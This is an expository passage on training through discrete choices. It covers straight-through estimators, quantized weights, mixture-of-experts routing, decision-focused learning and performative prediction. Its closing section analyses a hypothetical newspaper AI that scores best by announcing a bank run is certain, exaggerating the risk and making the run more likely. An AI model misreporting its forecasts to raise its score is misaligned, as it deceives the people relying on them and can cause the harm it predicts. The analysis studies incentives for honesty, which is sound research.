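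These proofs assume unlimited data. Jeong and colleagues extended them to finite samples for a network with both binary weights and binary units. If each input has n dimensions, a number of examples proportional to n² is enough for the weights, averaged over training, to approach the best binary weights, and about n⁴ examples are enough for the current weights to reach them. With noisy labels, the weights repeatedly reach the best setting exactly and then leave it, which resembles the flickering unit. In their experiments, the guarantees failed on inputs that were not normally distributed, though normalising the inputs helped.

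Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, found a special case in which the rule exactly follows the slope of a convex loss, which is easy to minimise but differs from the loss of the network with its binary units. Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata (2025), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator*, studied how such training progresses in very large linear models. Their theory predicts that the error plateaus and then drops sharply, so a run that seems stuck may not have finished learning. In their theory, the length of the plateau depends on the range of allowed values.

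### Why it often works for rounded weights

The rule usually works better than the two flickering units suggest. *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training* (Li, Ma and Cui, 2026) describes a case in which it provides the information that ordinary training lacks. The paper describes the loss as a flat-bottomed valley with steep sides. Full-precision training can stop anywhere on the flat floor, but rounding may then move the weights onto one of the sides.

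For example, suppose the loss is zero for weights between −0.55 and 0.55 and rises steeply outside that range, and the allowed values are whole numbers. A shadow weight of 0.52 has zero loss and zero slope, so full-precision training leaves it there. But it rounds to 1, where the loss is steep. The straight-through rule uses the slope at 1, which moves the shadow weight down. Once the shadow weight falls below 0.5, it rounds to 0, where both the loss and the slope are zero, so it stops moving.

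This account doesn't cover everything. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Shadow Weights*, trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, with 2-bit weights. The loss of the rounded model stayed low while the loss of the full-precision shadow model rose substantially. They argue that one should therefore analyse the rounded weights directly. If a weight moves one level in the direction its gradient favours, the change in loss is at most

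−s|g| + ½Ls²

where s is the gap between levels, g is the slope at the current level and L is a bound on the curvature. The first term is the improvement that the slope predicts, and the second is the largest possible penalty for curvature. A jump certainly helps if the first term outweighs the second.

For the loss −h + 2h², the slope at zero is −1 and the curvature is 4. For a jump from 0 to 1, the bound is −1 + 2 = +1, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement, and the loss rises by 1. If the unit could take values in steps of 0.1, the first step would change the loss by −0.1 + 0.02 = −0.08, an improvement. The rule is therefore more reliable with many closely spaced levels than with a few coarse ones. Reducing the learning rate doesn't have the same effect, because it makes jumps rarer but not smaller.

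### Weights that keep flipping

In *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training*, Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues (2022) showed that rounded weights flicker in the same way as the first unit. In a simple regression, the rounded weight spent more time at the level nearer the best value, and its average over time equalled that value. In MobileNetV2, a small image classifier trained with 3-bit weights on the ImageNet photographs, 4.93% of the weights were still oscillating at the end of training.

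Part of the damage was easy to repair. Many networks record running averages of their layers' outputs during training and later use them to rescale those outputs. Oscillating weights make these averages wrong, and recomputing them after training raised the 3-bit network's accuracy from 64.97% to 69.50%. The same correction added about two points with 4-bit weights and 0.1 points with 8-bit weights. It added less than 0.1 points to the accuracy of ResNet18, where each output sums over more weights, so individual flips tend to cancel out.

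The remaining question was whether the oscillating weights had ended up at good values. Nagel and colleagues tried several ways of choosing them:

| Treatment of the oscillating weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leave them where training stopped | 69.50% |
| Redraw them at random, keep the best draw | 69.85% |
| Search for the best combination after training | 70.12% |
| Freeze them during training | 70.33% |
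| Penalise distance from the nearest level during training | 70.37% |

The search result shows that training had missed a better setting of the same weights. Freezing these weights during training worked even better, which suggests that their flips also disturb the training of other weights. However, the gains are less than one percentage point and come from a kind of network that is especially sensitive to individual weights.

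The freezing method sets a weight to the level where it has spent more time. In the examples above, it correctly sets the first unit on and the second off. It can be wrong when the loss isn't quadratic. With a loss of h³ − 1.2h, the slopes are −1.2 when the unit is off and +1.8 when it is on, so the unit is off 60% of the time. Freezing would leave it off, with a loss of 0, even though the loss is lower when it is on, at −0.2.

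Other methods change the update itself. *CAGE* (2025) adds the gap between the shadow weight and its rounded value to the update, so that training balances a low loss against closeness to the allowed values. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) conjectures that the ordinary rule is usually good enough, and uses measured losses to correct its occasional errors. This combination resembles the mixed gradients for simulated robots.

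Xu and colleagues removed the shadow weight. Their method, QAR, stores only the rounded weights and randomly moves each one to a neighbouring level, with a higher probability when its gradient is larger. They compared it with straight-through training on Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion weights, using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. With 2-bit weights, perplexity on web text was 202 with QAR and 359 with straight-through training. With 4-bit weights, QAR was slightly worse, at 14.41 against 14.15, and with 8-bit weights the two were nearly equal at about 11. The 2-bit gain is large, but both 2-bit models predict text far worse than the 4-bit ones. QAR also reduces peak training memory by up to 26%, which may matter more in practice.

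Oscillation has become a bigger concern as developers have begun to train language models in 4-bit formats from the start, instead of rounding them afterwards. A high flip rate is a poor warning sign early in training, because the weights still have far to move and need to cross many levels. *Oscillation-Reduced MXFP4 Training for Vision Transformers* (2025) therefore divides the total distance the rounded weight travels by the total distance the full-precision weight travels. *TetraJet-v2* (2025) uses the same ratio for language models. In ten steps of the first example, h switches six times while a moves a total distance of 0.084, which gives a ratio of about 71. A weight moving steadily across many levels would have a ratio of about 1. According to *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026), oscillation tends to do more damage late in training, when the remaining improvements are small.

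### Estimates that use both options

The straight-through rule fails on the two small examples because it uses the slope at only one of the two outputs. ReinMax, Liu and colleagues' method, averages the slopes at both. This gives (−1.4 + 0.6)/2 = −0.4 in the first example and (−1 + 3)/2 = +1 in the second, which are the true differences in loss. The average is exact for any quadratic loss but can be wrong for others. For h³ − 1.2h, it gives +0.3, while the true difference is −0.2.

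In each step, ReinMax computes the slope only at the sampled output, not at both, and gives more weight to rare outputs so that the average over many samples is correct. Suppose the unit in the second example is on 5% of the time. For a two-option choice, ReinMax divides each slope by twice the probability of its output. This gives 3/0.1 = 30 when the unit is on and −1/1.9 = −0.53 when it is off. The average is +1, the correct value, but the standard deviation is about 6.7. The straight-through estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.9, but their average is −0.8, which has the wrong sign.

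Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, measured this trade-off in a network that compresses images into discrete codes and reconstructs them. The standard deviation was 7.400 for ReinMax and 2.733 for the straight-through rule. They reduced ReinMax's variance by averaging over some of the randomness and by subtracting a correlated quantity with a known or easily estimated average. The two resulting versions trained such networks better than ReinMax, although both added some bias.

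The averaging step comes from Gumbel-softmax, another widely used method. To choose among options with scores θ₁, θ₂ and so on, one can add independent random noise Gᵢ from a Gumbel distribution to each score and pick the highest total. Each option then wins with probability exp(θᵢ) / Σ exp(θⱼ), the softmax of the scores. The noise doesn't depend on the parameters, so the argmax is the only obstacle to differentiating. Gumbel-softmax replaces it with

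softmax((θ + G)/τ)

where τ is the temperature. The output is a set of weights that sum to 1. At a high temperature the options share the weight, and at a low one nearly all of it goes to the winner. A straight-through version uses the hard winner in the forward pass and this softmax only in the backward pass.

For a single on-off unit, the softmax is a smooth ramp that gets steeper as the temperature τ falls. At a low temperature, the gradient comes almost entirely from rare draws that land near the cutoff, about half on each side. Like ReinMax, the straight-through version then averages the two slopes equally and is exact for the two examples. But because so few draws contribute, the variance is high, as it was for steep contact in the simulators. Raising the temperature reduces the variance but increases the bias.

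A score-function gradient avoids the bias because it needs only the loss at the sampled output. Bengio and colleagues compared it with the straight-through rule in a network that recognised handwritten digits. Separate binary gates turned on about 10% of the network's 2,000 hidden units for each image. Test error was 1.39% with straight-through gates, 1.89% with score-function gates, and 1.60% in an otherwise similar network with deterministic gates. The score-function gates also needed a learning rate 100 times smaller than that of the rest of the network. These are small differences on an easy task, but they show that a biased estimate with low variance can train a network better than an unbiased one.

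### A router that sees only the experts it picks

The hidden units in that experiment were tiny "experts", and the gates determined which ones the network used. Many large language models now do this on a much larger scale. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router sends each token (a word or word fragment) to a few of many subnetworks, so the model can have a very large number of weights but use only a small share of them for each token.

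In a typical version, the router gives each expert i a score rᵢ for the token x and turns the scores into probabilities πᵢ with a softmax. It picks the set S of the k experts with the highest probabilities. The output of the layer, as *HyperRouter* (2023) also writes it, is their weighted sum:

y = Σ πᵢ fᵢ(x), summed over the experts i in S

where fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. The choice of S is a hard choice, but the weights πᵢ vary smoothly, so the router does get some gradient. For the score of expert i it is

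∂L/∂rᵢ = Σ (∂L/∂y · fⱼ(x)) × πⱼ(δᵢⱼ − πᵢ), summed over the experts j in S

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are the same expert and 0 otherwise. The weights of the chosen experts also receive gradient, while those of the unchosen experts receive none. The score of an unchosen expert does change, because the probabilities must sum to 1, but its output fᵢ(x) does not appear anywhere in the formula. The layer never computed it.

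Suppose a router picks one of two experts. For one token, the target is 1, expert A outputs 0.8 and expert B outputs 1. The router gives A a probability of 0.6, so the layer outputs 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and the squared error is 0.27. Raising A's probability brings the output closer to 1. The gradient is therefore −0.20 for A's score and +0.20 for B's, so a training step raises A's score and lowers B's. If the experts don't change, the loss falls towards 0.04. If the router had started out favouring B, the loss would have fallen towards 0.

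The gradient also omits the jump in the loss where the choice changes. When both probabilities are 0.5, the loss is 0.36 with A and 0.25 with B, a difference that a boundary term would include. The gradient for the scores would not change if B's output were 100 or −100.

The router can still learn to stop using a harmful expert. If A's output were −0.8, raising its probability would increase the loss, so training would lower A's score until the router chose B. But the router cannot learn from this gradient that B would do better than an A that is already useful. In the terms Krueger and colleagues introduced, the incentive to choose B is present but hidden.

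Some routers apply the softmax only to the scores of the chosen experts, so the scores of the other experts get no gradient from the task. If such a router picks only one expert, that expert's weight is always 1, so its score gets no gradient from the task either.

### Keeping all the experts in use

Because unchosen experts receive no gradient, small early differences between experts can grow. An expert with slightly higher scores gets more tokens, learns more from them and becomes more useful, so its scores rise further. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes the result as "routing collapse", in which the router consistently selects only a small group of experts and the others remain undertrained. Uneven use also slows computation because the processors that hold popular experts have more work.

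The usual remedy is to add a penalty for imbalance to the loss. For n experts, *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives it as

L_aux = n Σ fᵢPᵢ

where fᵢ is here the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. Training minimises the task loss plus λ times this penalty. The fractions come from hard choices and therefore have no useful gradient, so only the probabilities Pᵢ do. If one of four experts gets 70% of the tokens and the others get 10% each, the gradient is 2.8λ for the busy expert's average probability and 0.4λ for each of the others. Training therefore shifts probability away from the busy expert.

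The penalty does not depend on which expert suits a token, so a large λ can push tokens away from the experts that handle them best, while a small one may leave the load uneven. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) avoids this conflict by adding a bias to each expert's score. After each batch, a rule lowers the biases of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones. The biases affect only which experts the router picks, not how much weight their outputs get. For example, if expert A scores 0.70 with a bias of −0.15 and expert B scores 0.60 with no bias, the router compares 0.55 with 0.60 and picks B. The language model DeepSeek-V3 used this method, according to *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2025).

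Bengio and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2013 for a different kind of noisy unit. They worried that some units would "die", almost never switching on and so rarely receiving a gradient to bring them back. They proposed raising a unit's bias whenever it was active less often than a target rate.

Both remedies help the router indirectly. When balancing sends a token to B, the layer computes B's output, B learns from the token, and the router gets a gradient that depends on how useful B was. But that gradient still reflects only one of the two possible outcomes for the token. Balancing ensures that every expert receives tokens without ensuring that each token goes to the best expert.

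### Giving the router a denser signal

A straight-through estimator could give the router a gradient for experts it did not select, since it can use the slope of the loss with respect to a gate that is off. But that slope depends on the expert's output, so the layer would have to compute every expert for every token. *Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training* (2023) explains that standard training omits this part of the gradient because including it would eliminate the computational savings that make these models attractive.

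Its alternative, SparseMixer, approximates the missing part of the routing gradient while running only some of the experts. Like ReinMax, it borrows from numerical methods for solving differential equations. Switch Transformer, a well-known mixture-of-experts design, performed worse than an ordinary dense model in all three pretraining comparisons when trained without SparseMixer. Adding SparseMixer made the mixture-of-experts models perform consistently better than the dense one.

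Some newer methods do the extra computation during training. DenseMixer, which *ProbMoE* (2026) describes, runs every expert in training but keeps the top-k choice when the model is in use. Its gradient for the scores has the same form as the one above, but with a sum over all experts and an additional term for the chosen ones. In the two-expert example, the sum gives +0.05 for A's score and −0.05 for B's. These signs are the reverse of the earlier ones because B's better output now counts. The additional term still raises A's score by more than the sum lowers it, so the new information does not necessarily change the choice in a single step. *HyperRouter* gradually increases the number of active experts during training, from two to all of them.

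A router that relies on slopes can choose the wrong expert even if it has access to every expert's output. Suppose B outputs 10 instead of 1. The layer's current output of 0.48 is too low, so the slope of the loss favours experts with large positive outputs, and B looks far better than A. But if the router switched to B when both probabilities were 0.5, the output would jump from 0.4 to 5 and the loss would rise from 0.36 to 16. As with the unit whose loss was −h + 2h², the slope correctly predicts the effect of a small change but not of the whole jump.

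## Cost forecasts passed to a route planner

A mixture-of-experts router is part of the model, but in many businesses a separate optimisation program, called a solver, makes the hard choice after the model has finished. For example, a delivery company may use a model to forecast travel times and a solver to find the quickest route. In *Decision-Focused Learning*, a survey and benchmark of the field, Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) call this arrangement predict-then-optimise.

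Write c for the list of true road costs, ĉ for the forecasts, and x for a plan, a list of 1s and 0s that marks the roads it uses. The cost of a plan is c·x, the sum of the costs of its roads. The solver returns x*(ĉ), the plan with the lowest forecast cost. The loss that matters to the company is regret, the extra true cost of the chosen plan:

regret = c·x*(ĉ) − c·x*(c)

The forecasts affect which route the driver takes, but not the travel times themselves.

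The usual approach is to train the model for accuracy, for example on squared error, and to use the solver only afterwards. Perfect forecasts give perfect plans, but a more accurate forecast does not always give a better plan. Suppose two routes really take 10 and 12 minutes. If the model forecasts 20 and 30 minutes, the planner still picks the faster route, even though both forecasts are far off. If it forecasts 11.5 and 11, which is much more accurate, the planner picks the slower route and the trip takes two minutes longer. Decision-focused learning therefore trains the model on the quality of the resulting plans.

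### Why regret has no useful gradient

Suppose the forecasts for these routes are 13 and 11. The planner takes route 2, and the regret is 2. To train a model with parameters ω on this regret, the software would use the chain rule:

d(regret)/dω = d(regret)/dx* × dx*/dĉ × dĉ/dω

The first and last factors are easy to compute. The middle one is zero, as it was for the official's cutoff, because the planner takes route 2 whether the forecast for route 1 is 12.99 or 13.01. The plan changes only where the two forecasts tie.

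The same is true of all linear programs, which minimise a sum of costs subject to linear constraints. The allowed plans form a shape with flat faces, and at least one of its corners is always optimal. The shape has finitely many corners, so a continuous range of forecasts leads to a finite list of plans. This also applies to problems that require whole-number decisions, such as which parcels to load.

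Regret averaged over many days can have a slope, but that slope comes entirely from the boundary term, which ordinary gradient software omits. Plain gradient descent therefore cannot use it to improve route choices.

### A substitute loss with a slope

Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas developed a substitute for regret called SPO+, after "smart predict, then optimise". To derive it, add and subtract 2ĉ·x*(ĉ) in the formula for regret:

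regret = (c − 2ĉ)·x*(ĉ) + 2ĉ·x*(ĉ) − c·x*(c)

The first term is no larger than the maximum of (c − 2ĉ)·x over all plans. The second is no larger than 2ĉ·x*(c), because x*(ĉ) is the cheapest plan under the forecasts. Making both replacements gives an upper bound on regret, which is the SPO+ loss:

SPO+ = max over x of (c − 2ĉ)·x + 2ĉ·x*(c) − c·x*(c)

Equivalently, the loss is the difference between two plans' costs under the adjusted costs 2ĉ − c: the cost of the plan that is best under the true costs c, minus the cost of the cheapest plan under the adjusted costs. In the example, the adjusted costs are (2×13 − 10, 2×11 − 12) = (16, 10). Route 1 is best under the true costs and has an adjusted cost of 16. The lowest adjusted cost is 10, so the loss is 6.

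The loss has kinks where the cheapest plan changes, so training uses a subgradient, which extends the idea of a gradient to convex functions with kinks:

2(x*(c) − x*(2ĉ − c)) = 2((1, 0) − (0, 1)) = (2, −2)

A training step therefore lowers the forecast for route 1 and raises the one for route 2. With small steps, training stops when the forecasts reach 11.5 and 12.5 minutes. The forecast for route 1 is then one minute lower than the forecast for route 2, which is half the true difference.

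SPO+ is convex in the forecasts and never smaller than regret, so a loss of zero guarantees the best plan (barring ties). Mandi and colleagues add that, under certain assumptions about how costs vary, minimising the average SPO+ loss also minimises average regret. To see why, suppose the true costs vary symmetrically around their mean and the forecasts equal that mean. The factor of 2 then makes 2ĉ − c the mirror image of c, with the same distribution, so x*(c) and x*(2ĉ − c) have the same average. The average subgradient is therefore zero, and because the loss is convex, the average loss is at its minimum. The mean costs also give the lowest average regret, because a plan's average cost is the sum of the mean costs of its roads.

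This argument assumes that the model can predict the mean costs. If the model is too simple to do so, minimizing the SPO+ loss does not necessarily minimize regret.

### Changing the solver during training

Other methods keep regret as the loss and make the solver's output change gradually. One way is to add a penalty that favours mixed plans. Let the planner send a share s of the traffic along route 1 and minimise

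ĉ₁s + ĉ₂(1 − s) + (μ/2)(s² + (1 − s)²)

where μ sets the strength of the smoothing. The solution is s = ½ + (ĉ₂ − ĉ₁)/(2μ), cut off at 0 and 1. With μ = 4 and forecasts of 13 and 11, the planner sends a quarter of the traffic along route 1, and the gradient of regret is (0.25, −0.25), which points the right way. With μ = 1 the formula gives −0.5, so s is 0 and the gradient is zero again.

*Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues, 2025) showed that this problem is widespread. Researchers usually keep the smoothing weak so that smoothed plans resemble the real ones. Weak smoothing removes the jump at a tie but leaves regret flat over large regions away from the tie.

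They demonstrated this with a solver that picks the most valuable of 5 to 100 items. The true values and the forecasts were both the whole numbers from 1 up to the number of items, each in its own random order. In 20 simulations at each setting, the gradient of regret was zero whenever μ was below 1, the smallest gap between two forecasts. Stronger smoothing gave a nonzero gradient but distorted the plans. At μ = 5, the smoothed and true plans differed by 1.17 on average, on a scale where 2 means they have nothing in common.

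They propose keeping the smoothed solver but training on a substitute loss such as SPO+, whose gradient includes a difference between two plans that does not shrink to zero far from a tie. They tested this on shortest paths, knapsack problems (choosing the most valuable items that fit) and facility location, with two sizes of each. Training on substitute losses consistently gave lower regret on new cases than training on smoothed regret.

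The smoothing still helps when plans are nearly tied. With an ordinary solver, one substitute, a contrastive loss, has the subgradient x*(c) − x*(ĉ), which becomes zero as soon as the right plan is even slightly ahead. If two items are worth 5 and 10, training can stop at forecasts of 8 and 8.01, although a slight error on new data would reverse the choice. SPO+ keeps widening the gap until the better item leads by 2.5. With a smoothed solver, the contrastive loss also widens the gap beyond a tie, and this combination gave the lowest regret in their comparison of solvers.

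On larger problems, they paired the contrastive loss with DYS-Net, a fast approximate solver built from neural-network operations. For facility location, this combination had the lowest regret and the shortest training time of the decision-focused methods. On shortest paths, it had the second-lowest regret, after SPO+, and took a third as long to train.

The software can also smooth the solver's output by adding random noise to the forecasts, running the solver many times and averaging the plans. If the noise on each forecast is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the planner takes route 1 in about 8% of runs, and the gradient of average regret is about (0.21, −0.21). The software can estimate this gradient with a score-function calculation if the noise is large enough. With a standard deviation of 0.2, fewer than one run in a trillion would take route 1.

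In a related method, the model forecasts a distribution of costs, and training applies the score-function gradient to the regret of plans made from sampled costs. In their survey, Mandi and colleagues note that this method could also handle uncertain constraints, such as a road's capacity, but that the gradient's high variance can destabilise training.

Marin Vlastelica Pogančić and colleagues replaced the small change in the forecasts with a large one. Their method solves the problem once with the forecasts and once with the forecasts plus δ times the true costs, then uses the difference between the two plans as the gradient. With δ = 2, the second set of costs is (33, 35), so the planner switches to route 1 and the gradient is (1, −1). With δ = 0.5, the costs are (18, 17), so the plan stays the same and the gradient is zero.

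### Training without calling the solver

The methods described so far run a solver for every training example on every pass through the data. In the survey's machine-scheduling benchmark, a pass with SPO+ or any of several similar methods took almost 100 times as long as a pass of ordinary training for accuracy.

One way to save time is to learn the loss in advance. Sanket Shah and colleagues sample forecasts around each training example, measure the quality of the resulting decisions, and fit a convex function to the results. They then train the model on the fitted function, which takes little compute to differentiate. The fit is local, so it may be inaccurate when the model's forecasts are far from the sampled ones.

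Berden, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems*, avoid the fitting step. Their loss, LAVA, relies on a basic fact about linear programs, that a corner is optimal if and only if none of its neighbouring corners is cheaper. For each training example, an algorithm finds the neighbours of the best plan z* before training begins. The loss is then

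LAVA = Σ max(ĉ·z* − ĉ·z, −ε), summed over the neighbours z

In the two-route example, route 1's only neighbour is route 2. The loss is 13 − 11 = 2 and its gradient is (1, −1). Training stops once route 1's predicted cost is lower than route 2's by ε, usually 0.1. LAVA needs the best plans but not the true costs.

They tested it on random linear programs with 150 variables, a knapsack problem with 300 items, and shortest paths through a 5×5 grid. No other method beat it on both training time and regret on any of the three problems. On the first two, it trained much faster than SPO+ with only slightly higher regret. Its advantage was smaller on shortest paths, where finding the neighbouring corners took most of the time.

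Normalised regret was much lower with the stopping rule. With ε = 0.1, it was 1.6% on the random programs, 8.6% on the knapsack problem and 6.0% on shortest paths. Without the rule, training always widened the forecast gap, and regret was 16.6%, 15.6% and 24.3%.

If the records contain only costs, someone must still run a solver once per example to find the best plans. Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, removed this step too. They start from two properties of linear problems. Multiplying all the forecasts by the same positive number does not change the plan, and doubling all the true costs doubles the regret. The model therefore only needs to learn the proportions between costs, and should give more weight to examples with large costs. Their loss, WISE, does both:

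WISE = ‖c‖ × ‖ĉ − c/‖c‖‖²

where ‖c‖ is the length of the cost vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For true costs of 10 and 12 the length is 15.6, so the model learns to output 0.64 and 0.77. When costs vary, the best possible output is the mean cost vector divided by the mean length, which leads to the same plan as the mean costs.

In 20 trials on the 5×5 grid, WISE trained 4 to 100 times faster than the decision-focused methods. Its regret was lower than theirs when a linear model fitted the data well, and competitive when the linear model did not. On a knapsack problem with 16 items, its advantage was largest with 100 to 400 training examples.

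### When training on decisions beats accurate forecasting

Suppose route 2 always takes 12 minutes, while route 1 takes 10 minutes in light or moderate traffic and 34 in heavy traffic. The three conditions are equally common. The model's forecast for route 1 must be a straight-line function of traffic level, coded as 0 for light, 1 for moderate and 2 for heavy. The line with the lowest squared error forecasts 6, 18 and 30 minutes. In moderate traffic the planner therefore takes route 2, which is two minutes slower than route 1.

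Training on SPO+ can instead lead to forecasts of −1, 11 and 23 minutes. The planner then takes the best route every day and the SPO+ loss is zero, although the total squared error rises from 96 to 243. No straight line can fit all three travel times, but the errors that remain after SPO+ training do not change the route. WISE does not take the available plans into account, and here its best straight-line fit also leads the planner to wrongly choose route 2 in moderate traffic.

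A more flexible model could forecast 10, 10 and 34, and training it for accuracy would be enough. According to the survey, Elmachtoub and colleagues proved that, with enough data, training for accuracy does better than decision-focused training if the model can represent the true relationship, and worse if it cannot.

The survey's benchmark compared ten decision-focused methods with training for forecast accuracy on seven problems, though not every method applied to every problem. In the 5×5 grid, a linear model forecast 40 road costs from five features. When the true relationship was linear, training for accuracy had the lowest regret, SPO+ was slightly behind, and the other methods were much worse. When the relationship was most curved, all but one of the decision-focused methods had lower regret than training for accuracy.

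Most of the benchmark's models were linear, which favours decision-focused training, but the largest advantage came with a neural network that forecast the cost of crossing each square of a map from the video game *Warcraft II*. Every decision-focused method tested on this task did much better than training for accurate forecasts, and the gap widened as the maps grew from 12 to 30 squares on a side. Mandi and colleagues suggest that the same level of error is more likely to change at least one step of the path in a larger map.

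No method was best on every problem, though SPO+ was consistently good. When choosing investments under a risk limit, training for forecast accuracy worked very well. SPO+ did slightly better except when the true relationship was linear, but four other decision-focused methods did worse. In the scheduling problem, the methods that smoothed the solver performed poorly, probably because they ignored the requirement that decisions be whole numbers.

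Having too little data can also limit the benefit of decision-focused training. The survey describes a delivery-routing project where decision-focused training on fewer than 200 examples brought no advantage.

### What the forecasts mean afterwards

In the two-route example, the true times are 10 and 12 minutes and the forecasts start at 13 and 11. If training can move both forecasts freely in very small steps, the losses lead to these results:

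| Training loss | Gradient at the start | Final forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (6, −2) | 10 and 12 |
| Regret | (0, 0) | 13 and 11 |
| Regret, smoothed with μ = 1 | (0, 0) | 13 and 11 |
| Regret, smoothed with μ = 4 | (0.25, −0.25) | 10 and 14 |
| SPO+ | (2, −2) | 11.5 and 12.5 |
| LAVA | (1, −1) | 11.95 and 12.05 |
| WISE | (386, 320) | 0.64 and 0.77 |

Every loss with a nonzero gradient leads to the right route, but only squared error also gets the times right. The forecasts that SPO+ produces also depend on where training starts. If the forecasts started at 113 and 111, SPO+ training would stop at 111.5 and 112.5, again with zero regret.

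Variation in the data restores some of the missing information. If the cost difference between the two routes varies symmetrically from day to day, the average SPO+ loss is lowest when the forecast difference equals the mean difference. The loss still does not determine the overall level of the forecasts, because every plan uses exactly one route. Similarly, in the 5×5 grid, where drivers can go only north or east, every path uses eight roads, so adding ten minutes to every road would not change any plan. WISE preserves the ratio between costs but not their size, so it gives the same output for true costs of 10 and 12 as for 20 and 24.

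None of this affects a planner that only compares the same routes every day, but it matters to anyone else who uses the forecasts. For example, the straight-line SPO+ model predicts that a trip in light traffic takes minus one minute, so a dispatcher could not use it to promise customers arrival times.

A second planner can also choose the wrong route. Suppose route 2 closes and the only alternative is a detour of 25 minutes. In heavy traffic the SPO+ model forecasts 23 minutes for route 1, so the planner takes it, and the trip takes 34 minutes. The model trained for accuracy forecasts 30, so the planner correctly takes the detour. SPO+ training had confined the model's errors to places where they were harmless, but here they add nine minutes to the trip. Mandi and colleagues list performance on similar but different planning problems as an open question for the field.

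The survey also describes a system for choosing which ships port officials should inspect. A model forecasts how many deficiencies each ship has, and a solver uses the forecasts to select ships for the limited number of inspectors. Because the solver was slow, the developers trained the model with a loss based on pairwise comparisons. This loss rewards correct ordering, so a forecast of six deficiencies may help put a ship in the right order for inspection even if it is a poor estimate of what the inspectors will find.

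## A public forecast that can cause a bank run

The route planner's travel-time forecasts changed which road a driver took, but not how long each road took. Many public forecasts change what they predict. If a newspaper reports that a bank is likely to suffer a run, depositors may withdraw their money and cause one. The original *Performative Prediction* paper, published by Juan Perdomo and colleagues in 2020, gave this subject its mathematical framework (the later review has the same title).

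They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

A performative optimum is a model with the lowest performative risk when each model is evaluated on the data it brings about. A performatively stable point is a model that no other model beats when all are evaluated on the data the stable model brings about, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

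The paper illustrates the difference with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and the chance of heads rises by 0.2 percentage points for every point the forecast goes above that. The stable forecast is 75%, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 83.3%, although the coin then lands heads only 76.7% of the time. That forecast is wrong, but it makes the coin slightly easier to predict, and the average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833.

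### Three honest forecasts for one bank

The bank-run example comes from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A newspaper's AI publishes a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers react, and the actual chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

An honest forecast here is a fixed point, a value p equal to f(p), the actual chance of a run once depositors have seen the forecast. The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Any other forecast is inaccurate once published. A forecast of 0.3 reassures depositors, and the actual chance is 0.246, while a forecast of 0.7 alarms them, and the chance is 0.718.

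Suppose the AI earns the quadratic score, which for two outcomes equals 1 minus twice the squared error. This score is strictly proper: without the readers' reaction, only the honest forecast would score best. With the readers' reaction included, the average scores are:

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.838 |
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.844 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
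| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

The AI scores best by announcing that a run is certain, which exaggerates the risk and makes a run more likely. Moving the forecast from 0.9 to 1 raises the actual chance of a run to 0.946. An honest forecast of an event with that probability would score 0.898, and announcing 1 instead of 0.946 lowers the score by only 0.006.

The best forecast depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, which imposes an unlimited penalty on a forecast of 1 that turns out wrong, the best forecast is about 0.973, with an actual chance of about 0.937. But no strictly proper rule makes 0.6 the best of the three honest forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the score for honest forecasts is always a convex function of the probability, so an honest forecast between two others scores less than at least one of them.

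### Where ordinary training settles

Now let a training procedure adjust p in small steps to raise the score. The average score is

S(p) = 1 − 2[f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p²]

and its slope is

dS/dp = 4(f(p) − p) + 2(2p − 1)f′(p)

where f′ is the rate at which the actual chance changes with the forecast. The term 4(f(p) − p) rewards accuracy. The other term comes from the forecast's influence on depositors.

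Ordinary training keeps only the accuracy term, because the software treats each observed outcome as a fixed number. When the forecast is below 0.1 or between 0.6 and 0.9, the actual chance of a bank run is higher than the forecast, so training raises the forecast. When the forecast is between 0.1 and 0.6 or above 0.9, the actual chance is lower, so training lowers the forecast. Training that starts below 0.6 therefore settles at 0.1, and training that starts above 0.6 settles at 0.9.

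These resting points are honest under any strictly proper scoring rule, for any number of outcomes. Let f(p) be the actual chance once forecast p is published, and let S(p, q) be the expected score of forecast p when the actual chance is q. A forecast p* is performatively stable if it maximises S(p, f(p*)) over all p, with f(p*) held fixed. Under a strictly proper rule the only maximiser is f(p*), so p* = f(p*). Conversely, if p* = f(p*), then S(p, f(p*)) = S(p, p*), which properness ensures is maximised at p = p*, so p* is stable.

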